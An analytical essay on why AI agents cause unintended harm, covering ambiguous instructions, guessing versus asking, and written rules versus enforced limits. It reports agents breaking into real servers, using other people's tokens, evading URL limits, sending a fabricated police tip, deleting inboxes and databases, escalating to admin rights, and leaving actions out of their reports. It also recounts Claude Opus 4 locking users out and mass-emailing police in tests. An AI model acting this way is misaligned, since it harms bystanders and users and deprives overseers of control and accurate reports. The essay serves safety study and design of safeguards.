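Jones and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous request. An agent had to edit a computer's settings for SSH, a protocol for remote login, to create an account with restricted rights. The user wanted the change to affect only this account, but the agent interpreted the request as applying to the whole machine. It enabled password logins globally, which made every account easier to attack. Names can also be ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real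 website. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real site and broke into it.

Requests that leave out an obvious limit are probably more common. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a folder rarely adds "but keep anything I might still need", and Jones and colleagues found that vague cleanup requests repeatedly led agents to delete too much. In the exercise with the fictional company, Anthropic also left out a limit. It told the model that it had no internet access, but didn't restrict where it could look for the flag, a hidden piece of text that proves an attack has succeeded. No restriction was needed while the model was offline, but a configuration error gave it internet access, and the prompt contained nothing to keep it away from real systems.

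Instructions are likely to conflict when they accumulate over time or come from several people. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that the system prompt for Claude 4 was as long as a book chapter, and doubts that anyone can find all the conflicts in it. For example, a model that must refuse to assist illegal activity but must also respect the user's privacy has no clear course when it finds evidence that the user has committed a crime. Anthropic saw the result in artificial tests of Claude Opus 4, according to the system card quoted in BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025). When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and a system prompt with a phrase like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to the media and the police.

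The best-known case of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, had deleted much of her inbox. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and ended the process.

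Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the scaffolding replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue concluded that the summary had left out her condition. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but this, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weak evidence of what was in its context window at the time. If Yue is right, better wording would not have saved her emails, because her instruction was already clear. The condition needed to be somewhere compaction could not remove it, for example as a block on the delete tool, built into the scaffolding.

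### Why agents guess instead of asking

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions could stop and ask, but its training may have taught it to guess. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. These exercises often include no user who could answer a question.

Suppose an agent correctly guesses what the user means with probability *p*. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, so guessing earns *p* on average. If nobody can answer a question, asking earns 0, and guessing is better even when the guess is unlikely to be right. If a simulated user does answer, but the time or annoyance involved reduces the reward by *c*, asking earns 1 − *c*. Asking is then better only if *c* < 1 − *p*, so an agent that usually guesses right will seldom ask.

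The calculation so far ignores the harm a wrong guess can do. If that harm is *h*, measured in the same units as the reward, guessing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*, and asking is better when *c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *h*). For an agent that guesses right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95) and loses a tenth of the task's value by asking (*c* = 0.1), asking is better once *h* exceeds 1, meaning that a wrong guess does more harm than the whole task is worth. But if the training exercise checks only whether the task was finished, *h* is effectively zero, and the agent learns to guess when it should ask.

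Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reports a similar explanation from Anthropic for its own models: if a training exercise mistakenly rewards a workaround, Claude retains the method and may use it elsewhere. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic is fixing or removing the exercises that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

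### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive" (October 9 report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026), but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

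One of the random pages described a homicide and contained a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect. The model had invented the witness, the sighting and the description. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

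This is mainly a case of a missing limit. Most people would take it for granted that they shouldn't send invented evidence to the police, even as an exercise. But the list of prohibitions may have made things worse, because by forbidding destructive submissions, Anthropic implied that other submissions were acceptable. "Destructive" is also ambiguous, since a false tip deletes nothing but could send detectives after an innocent person. The model left the name field blank, which is consistent with following the list literally, since it prohibited entering personal data.

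The instruction to perform a task also suited this page poorly, because the obvious task was to supply information about a killing and the model had none. The model could have skipped the page or filled in the form without sending it, but the instruction didn't encourage either.

According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though the company may revise this view after further analysis. If so, the model made something like a negligent mistake about what would happen to its text. The police department was more concerned that an AI system had presented a fabrication as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. Both accounts can be true, because the tip would have misled a reader whether or not the model meant it to.

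Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* reports that Anthropic conceded its instructions had been imprecise. A sixth prohibition, "never submit a form", would probably have stopped the tip to the Philadelphia police, but it would not cover a page that offers a chat window or an email address instead. A rule that states its purpose, such as "do nothing that a real person outside this test will receive", would cover more cases.

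### Finishing the task at someone else's expense

Nothing obstructed the model on the police page, which makes the false tip unlike most of the other cases in Anthropic's report. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's name for these, "persistence", which means that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Search Engine Journal and Clubic describe several cases in which something got in the model's way:

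| Model and task | Obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, a scientific analysis with a university's public tool | The tool returned an error | It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation |
| Claude Mythos 5, working out where a photo was taken | The public data it wanted was available only for a fee | It took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and queried the map's server directly |
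| Claude Mythos 5, a statistical project for an Anthropic researcher | A state agency charged for the data | It used a token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor, and did not pay |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reading web pages | Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses, to block attacks hidden in long ones | They used free services that shorten addresses |
| An unreleased research model, filling in a practice form | The practice copy did not load, or the model closed it by accident | It submitted the real government form |

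Anthropic acknowledges that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An impossible task contains a hidden conflict between instructions. If a user asks an agent to run an analysis with a certain tool, the agent has to both finish the analysis and use that tool, and it can't do both once the tool stops working. In this situation, Mythos Preview finished the analysis through a break-in at a university. It could have reported the error instead, which most researchers would have preferred.

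Calling the university case a misunderstanding would be odd, though, because nobody who asks for a calculation needs to add that the assistant must not exploit a security flaw to get it. The two cases about paid data are less clear-cut. Everyone who opens the agency's dashboard receives a token, and an honest person might think that whatever the token unlocks is free. Here the agent needed to know something about the website's terms that may not have been in its instructions.

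In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), connects the case with specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.

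Yue bore the damage herself and could have prevented it by choosing a safer set-up, but the gym assistant displaced another customer, who had no agent, had given no instruction and had no opportunity to object. The user may even have been pleased with the booking until they learned how the assistant had obtained it. This makes clarifying questions less convincing as a general solution. If the assistant had asked, "Shall I take this person off the list?", many users would have said no, but a user who said yes would have been giving away somebody else's place.

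### What happens when researchers test vague requests

These cases show that agents can fill gaps badly, but not how readily they do it. *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The 90 tasks were of three types: harmless-looking requests that the context makes harmful, ambiguous requests that require the agent to make assumptions, and requests with contradictory or impossible goals. An instruction to make a computer more secure by turning off its firewall would be of the third type. Across nine models, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of cases on average. Prompts that urged caution reduced the rate, but a substantial problem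 remained. The paper also describes an "execution-first bias", in which the model considers how to act but not whether it should.

The researchers wrote those tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the 80.8% doesn't tell us how often it occurs in ordinary work. Jones and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary requests with a method they call AutoElicit, which works in several steps:

1. They began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as managing files and editing documents.
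2. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that might plausibly occur and changed the wording slightly to make it more likely. Other models checked that the new wording resembled a real request, still had a safe reading and didn't direct the agent to do the harm. This produced 361 starting points.
3. An agent carried out the request, and further models judged whether it had done anything harmful.
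4. If it had not, a language model rewrote the request and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

To show that the new wording mattered, the researchers ran the original tasks five times each with Haiku 4.5 and with Operator, an agent from OpenAI, and kept only the tasks that caused no harm in any run. AutoElicit then elicited harmful behaviour from Haiku for up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% in tasks involving several programs. The figures for Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, did no better, at roughly 85% to 87% on a smaller sample, but the researchers had not filtered out tasks that might cause harm in their original wording. About one in ten of the starting points with Haiku led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical.

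The automatic judge flagged too many runs as harmful. Three researchers reviewed a selection of the flagged runs and confirmed 79.5% of them. They also reviewed 50 runs the judge had labeled harmless and agreed with 98% of those labels.

These percentages describe what a persistent search can find, not everyday rates, because between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successful requests needed at least one rewrite after the first attempt. Repeated attempts would also raise the percentages even if the wording made no difference. The filter left 58 of the 66 tasks for Haiku, which suggests that the original wording caused harm in perhaps 3% of runs. At that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful run about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97^10). But 60% to 70% is far above 26%, so it is reasonable to conclude that small changes of wording do cause harm. A transfer test also supports this conclusion.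 Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-verified requests to seven other agents, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests, depending on the agent, led to unsafe behaviour in at least one of three runs.

Jones and colleagues use the term "unintended behaviour" narrowly. They exclude slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. They count only harm that the agent worked towards, judging by its chain of thought where it wrote one. The SSH agent is a typical case. It intended, in the functional sense, to change the settings for the whole machine, but it wrongly thought the user wanted this. When the researchers grouped hundreds of successful requests by theme, they found that agents do not reliably default to simple protective habits, such as preserving data, keeping changes narrow and using no more permissions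 than necessary.

An agent can also deal with a gap in its instructions by asking a question. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues took descriptions of real software bugs and removed details that an agent would need to fix them. A simulated user had the full description and could answer questions. Agents that asked for the missing details performed up to 74% better than agents that could not ask. However, the models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they were poor at judging when to ask.

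Those models are old now, and newer agents do ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, but the number of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked the right ones. For example, an agent can ask which of two designs the user prefers and then delete a folder without asking.

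### Is ambiguity the main cause?

AutoElicit shows that the same agent can do a task safely under one wording and harmfully under another. This finding and Anthropic's admission about unclear and impossible tasks only partly support the conclusion that agents do harm mainly because people instruct them badly.

Agents also break clear instructions. In a separate case from the October report, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to fill in an online form and stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a New York Times report in which anonymous sources say that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. Haiku 4.5 also sent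 the false tip. A ban on submitting forms would have made the tip less likely, but evidently might not have prevented it.

Incidents also happen when instructions are explicit. PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, and an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database in 2025 during a freeze that forbade any changes. AISI's agents left the intended scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed. After one of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

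These rules look clear, but like any rule they leave something open. "Stop before submission" doesn't specify which button submits the form, and a ban on changes may not mention the particular command the agent is about to run. Nearly all instructions are incomplete in this way, however, including the great majority that cause no trouble, so ambiguity can't satisfactorily explain why some runs end in harm and others do not.

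The difference seems to depend largely on what the agent does when an instruction is unclear or incomplete. In the transfer test, the same requests led some agents to do harm more often than others. Differences in capability do not fully explain this, since EvoCUA-32B, an open-source agent that performs comparably to Operator on OSWorld, had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour. Wording affects how often an agent has to guess, but the harm from a wrong guess depends on the agent's habits. An agent that keeps data when in doubt can be told to "clean up" repeatedly without destroying anything important.

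When an agent's vendor attributes an incident to ambiguous instructions, it shifts the work of fixing the problem to customers, who are expected to write better instructions. Anthropic could not do this with the false tip, because it had supplied both the instructions and the model. It is changing its tests and its training.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that never guessed and instead asked about every gap in its instructions would be nearly useless. A task of two hundred steps contains dozens of small choices, and a user who has to make all of them saves little work by using an agent. Frequent questions also stop working as a safeguard, because people who get many approval requests begin to approve them without reading.

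The usual compromise is to have the agent ask only before it does something that it can't reverse or that affects someone outside the task. This fits the earlier calculation, because *h* is likely to be large for these acts. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may interact with other organisations' services or other users. Centrum.cz reports that Google's web-browsing agent is meant to ask the user to confirm before it sends a message or submits a form.

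Such a rule would have covered the false tip, the gym's waiting list and the online form that Haiku 4.5 was supposed to leave unsent, but each case shows something else the rule needs. There may have been nobody to ask during the Philadelphia run, so an agent that works unattended should leave the act undone by default. In the gym case, the agent should have refused to remove another customer even if the user had approved. Haiku 4.5 expected another confirmation page when it sent the online form, so a rule that relies on the agent to recognise an irreversible act would have failed there.

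Yue had given OpenClaw a rule of this kind, in plain words, and the agent still deleted her emails. Putting the rule into the scaffolding is safer, since the scaffolding can block any call to a delete tool or any form submission until a person approves it. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model retaining the rule or applying it correctly. But scaffolding can recognise only broad types of action, so it would block a harmless search form as well as a police tip unless someone had set it up to distinguish them.

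The rule does not cover the SSH case. A setting on the user's own computer is easy to change back and sends nothing to anyone, so the agent would not have had to ask under either condition. But until someone noticed the mistake, every account on the machine would have been open to password attacks. In cases like this, the agent needs to habitually choose the narrowest change that completes the task. Jones and colleagues found that even the strongest agents they tested did not do this reliably.

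## Unexpected context and misunderstood capabilities

An agent can do harm while following a clear instruction if somebody is wrong about the facts. In a case of unexpected context, the surroundings differ from what the agent or its user assumed. In a case of misunderstood capability, someone is wrong about what the agent, a tool or a permission can do. Suppose the office manager's agent practises on what is supposed to be a copy of the supplier's shop. If the shop is real and 40 boxes of paper arrive, the cause is unexpected context. If the agent knows the shop is real but thinks the "save basket" button only stores a list, when it starts a monthly order, the cause is a misunderstood capability.

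The two causes need different fixes. An agent that checks its surroundings before acting may discover that the shop is real, but it won't learn what the button does that way. To avoid misusing the button, it needs documentation, a harmless trial or permissions too narrow to start a monthly order. Many incidents involve both causes.

### Wrong about the surroundings

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. In the AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes losing the community's entire course platform on the night of February 26, 2026. He was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code and Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, and records the ones it manages in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the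 course platform, but he put both into one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create new ones.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed it out to the agent for comparison.
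4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then announced that it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes what the state file lists.

Grigorev let it go ahead, because it seemed logical that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That reasoning was sound until the agent swapped the files. The state file now listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of homework and projects. The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm what it would delete. The automated snapshots disappeared too, but Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes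 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-written entry in the monitor, describes the data as lost and does not mention the recovery.

The software engineer Bruno Lemos reported a simpler case in July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, which collects several such reports, he had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's automated tests and then a cleanup step that emptied the users table and any tables linked to it. The cleanup would have been harmless on a test database, but the address the project listed for its test database pointed to the live one.

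Lemos hadn't asked for any tests. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the agent decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests". But coding agents routinely run tests, and an engineer who trusted the same address and ran those tests would also have emptied the tables.

People who try to isolate an agent can wrongly assume they have succeeded. In September 2026, a Claude Code user reported that an agent had deleted about 48,000 files from a live project while repairing supposedly isolated copies. The copies contained junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another place on the disk. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, followed them into the live project. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has independently verified this account. The Claude models that attacked real companies also started with false information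 about their surroundings, because Anthropic had told them they were offline.

### What agents do after an error

Lemos's agent apparently received no sign that anything was wrong, but an agent that finds a file missing or a page blocked learns at once that its surroundings are not as it assumed. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to such errors. It defines an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error in the environment, when the agent has received no hostile input.

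The researchers ran agents in containers (self-contained software environments) that they had set up to produce seven kinds of error. Four were local, such as a missing file or one the agent had no permission to read. Three involved the web: a page that returned "not found", a page that lacked the requested details, and a site that refused further requests after receiving too many. The agents also did each task without the error, for comparison. Most runs used GPT-5, but the study also included other OpenAI models, one model each from Google and xAI, and a small pilot with Claude.

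A language model then searched the record of each run for 13 kinds of behaviour and rated the severity of any it found. The behaviours included searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers, weakening security settings and making false claims in the final report. Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity.

The agents disclosed only 51% of these behaviours to the user. An agent might reasonably leave out a plan it never carried out, but the final reports also omitted 41% of the behaviours that agents carried out successfully. Disclosure depended heavily on the scaffolding. With GPT-5 as the model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported 86% of the behaviours, while an open-source system called Magentic-One reported 54%. However, Codex also produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims in the GPT-5 runs, so users could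 not trust its reports just because it disclosed more.

One agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, opened a log of administrator commands and found that it could use administrator rights. It then printed the computer's whole environment, which contained the secret value from the file and the researchers' access key for OpenAI. In another run, the agent requested a data file that did not exist and received an ordinary web page from a Google address. It processed the page's code as if it were the data and reported meaningless findings as a successful analysis.

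In a trial run before the main study, an agent powered by GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained an AI safety test with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's controls flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

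The 64.9% comes from runs that all contained an error planted by the researchers, and the coding agents had full access to files and commands, so it does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. In the main experiment with GPT-5, the missing web page accounted for 120 of the 228 error runs per agent system, so the total depends heavily on that one situation. Some of the behaviours are also debatable. Emailing a site's owner to ask for a missing file counts as unauthorised outreach, although many users might welcome it. In one scenario, the user had asked for a protected file, so using administrator rights to open it was arguably part of the job.

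The comparison runs are more convincing than the headline figure. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The errors clearly triggered the behaviours, though which of them deserve the word "meltdown" is debatable.

More reasoning did not help, as GPT-5 had meltdowns at every level of "thinking effort". Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without, and runs with meltdowns took even more. A step limit could therefore prevent meltdowns, but Jha and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that it would also sacrifice a lot of useful work. Settings that encourage persistence can make matters worse. In the Claude pilot, an agent found that the network was blocking a website, stopped and wrote down what it had learned. A mode that makes the agent continue until it reaches its goal then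 restarted it, and it found two ways around the block while looking for a file that had never existed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary error, but several people's mistaken ideas about a token, an interface and a backup made it much worse. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. On April 24, 2026, events went as follows:

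1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not fit.
2. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account.
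4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request that identified the volume by its number. Railway's programming interface (API) asked for no confirmation and carried out the request at once.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared from view along with it. By Crane's account, the whole deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one fits the event, since wiping the live database would not have fixed a login problem in staging.

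The people involved were mistaken too. Crane thought the token worked only for domains and says he would never have stored it otherwise. He had also relied on backups, but according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's chief executive had misjudged what the company's own interface allowed, and when Crane raised the alarm, he replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

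At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data in the database. He says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, and customers can undo them until then. Its web dashboard, where people manage their data by hand, already worked this way.

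Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced one with full access. Both men have a stake in the answer, and both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would presumably have protected the live database. But Crane may have needed to manage domains in production, and of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the fourth, a login system for outside apps, has permissions detailed enough to allow changes to domains while forbidding deletions.

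### Permissions and commands that did more than expected

In September 2026, technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Muse, Meta's AI agent, to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The business newspaper Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's address for the pickup. Robb later realised that he had allowed this himself by choosing "Always" in a permission prompt. He had thought that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer.

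Meta replied that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. If the prompt was unclear, Muse stayed within its permission but went beyond what Robb had knowingly agreed to. Someone tired of being asked about messages could easily choose "Always" and forget that it may also cover a sale and a home address.

Agents misunderstand their tools in much the same way. The AI Incident Database describes a developer who let Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal project in July 2026. The agent ran a command called "migrate diff", whose name suggests that it only compares two versions of a database. The command makes the comparison using a scratch database, which it first empties. The agent supplied the live database's address as the scratch database, and the command dropped all 22 of its tables. Unlike Lemos's agent, which had used an address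 with the wrong label, this agent used a correct address but misunderstood what the command would do with it.

The best-known case of this kind happened on July 10, 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer was running GPT-5.6 Sol in a highly autonomous mode of Codex when a sub-agent doing a cleanup deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder before he stopped it.

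Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the fault in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Programs find the user's personal folder by looking up a setting called HOME. The model tries to point this setting to a temporary folder, then makes "an honest mistake" and deletes the real home folder. Sottiaux doesn't say exactly how this happens. One plausible explanation is that the change applies to only one command, and the agent runs the cleanup as a separate command, where HOME still has its old value.

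Other companies' agents make similar mistakes. Willison (2025) recorded a December 2025 incident in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The delete command listed three project folders and then, by accident, the symbol for the home folder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day before Shumer's loss, had warned in general terms that the new model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates were low. In one example, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and began to remove work from them. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* notes that unsaved work may have been lost before the user objected. The card also linked such behaviour to system prompts that urge the model to be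 especially persistent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. This agrees with what happened in the Claude pilot.

The card also contained a test of accidental destruction, in which a model must finish a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, partly to make it more autonomous. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but matched it on a combined measure that also required finishing the task.

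These results gave little reason to expect what happened to Shumer. An agent can preserve every edit a user has made to a document and still misread the setting for where the user's files are stored. A user also could not have learned from the general warning that a request for a temporary folder might lead to the loss of their home folder.

### Bad engineering or a bad decision?

Many engineers think these incidents can be explained without a theory of AI. They blame familiar problems: overly broad permissions, deletions without confirmation, and backups that could be lost along with the data. Vaughan points out that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, and none happened in Codex's sandbox (which confines the agent to certain files and actions) or in modes that require approval. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's API handled the agent's request like one from an ordinary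 script. Grigorev blames himself for delegating commands he should have reviewed.

This view is practical because a 48-hour delay protects the data from a careless agent, a faulty script or a tired employee, without anyone having to work out why the agent acted as it did.

But Vaughan's observation doesn't clear the agent. If every driver who went through a windscreen had not worn a seat belt, that would be a good argument for seat belts, but it wouldn't show who caused the crashes. Crane's token was already too powerful before the agent found it, but the deletion also required an agent that would search an unrelated file for a token and then delete a volume without checking what was on it.

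Comparisons between models are better evidence against the purely engineering view. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. These are a company's claims about its own products, but if they are right, the danger changes with the model even when the surroundings are comparable, so the model's own behavior must be one of the causes.

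OpenAI also treated both as causes in its response to the deletions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that this is "not how we want the system to behave", even for users who have switched off the safeguards. His planned remedies included new instructions to the model, a push towards safer permission modes and more safeguards in the scaffolding.

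The agent's share of the fault varies, and one way to judge it is to ask whether a competent, cautious engineer with the same information would have made the same mistake. Lemos's test address would have fooled many people, although checking the number of users in the table might have revealed the problem. Grigorev knew his own systems, saw the agent announce the destructive command, and found it reasonable. At PocketOS, hardly any cautious engineer would have used a token from an unrelated file to delete something on a guess. Shumer's sub-agent could have avoided the damage by displaying the folder's path before deleting it, which takes one short command.

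The missing check is therefore a separate fault, at least where checking takes little effort and the action is hard to undo. Customers can't fix it, since only the developer can train the model to check, but they can arrange their systems so that a missing check does less harm.

### Written rules and enforced limits

A written rule is text that the model reads, such as Yue's instruction that OpenClaw should wait for her approval. An enforced limit, such as a block on the delete tool, is applied outside the model, by the scaffolding, the operating system or the service that receives the request. Crane makes this distinction by calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

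The PocketOS rules show how a written rule can be worded too narrowly. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. Any sensible reader would extend the rule to a far more destructive action, as the agent did after the deletion. A token without permission to delete would have blocked the request regardless of how the agent interpreted the rule.

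Codex has a typical enforced limit. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent in automatic mode can freely read and edit files and run commands inside its working folder, but it has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the internet. This limit would very probably have saved Shumer's home folder.

It might not have saved Lemos's database. A person who saw a request to run the project's tests over the network would probably have agreed, because they too would have believed that the address led to a test database. Other enforced limits have gaps as well:

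| Enforced limit | A loss it could have prevented | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change files only in its working folder | Shumer's home folder | The user turns it off to avoid interruptions |
| A token permits only the operations that its job requires | PocketOS's database | The provider offers no such token, or makes a broader one easier to create |
| Deletions take effect after 48 hours | PocketOS's database | Another route to the same data deletes at once |
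| A person approves each destructive step | Robb's unexpected sale | The person shares the agent's false belief, or has already chosen "Always" |

Enforced limits also depend on people's beliefs about the environment and what each tool can do, and those beliefs can be wrong in the same ways as an agent's. Before the incident, Railway had the 48-hour delay only on its dashboard, but the agent used the API. Codex always requires approval for a destructive call to an outside tool if the tool is labeled as destructive, but this safeguard may not work if the tool's maker forgot the label.

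Grigorev chose the strictest arrangement. His agents no longer run Terraform commands. They generate a plan, and he reads it and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. He concedes that someone could still remove the protection with a command, but they would have to do it deliberately.

An agent can also deliberately work around an enforced limit, because it sees the limit as just another error. In the meltdown study, "permission denied" was one of the errors that led agents to look for a workaround. The test computer let them use administrator rights without a password, and many did. If a limit has a gap, an agent that runs into the limit may therefore find the gap. Written rules and training are still useful for this reason, and training can at least teach an agent to stop and tell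 the user when a system refuses a request.

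## How autonomy enlarges the damage

A tired engineer could have deleted PocketOS's database with the same single request. People also misread instructions and misjudge commands, so autonomy affects how much damage a mistake does more than whether the mistake happens. A more autonomous agent takes more steps without a person's approval, and each of those steps gives people one fewer chance to notice that something is wrong.

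### A simple model of the loss

A short formula gives the loss from a mistake that repeats:

loss = (harmful actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × harm per action) − what people can undo

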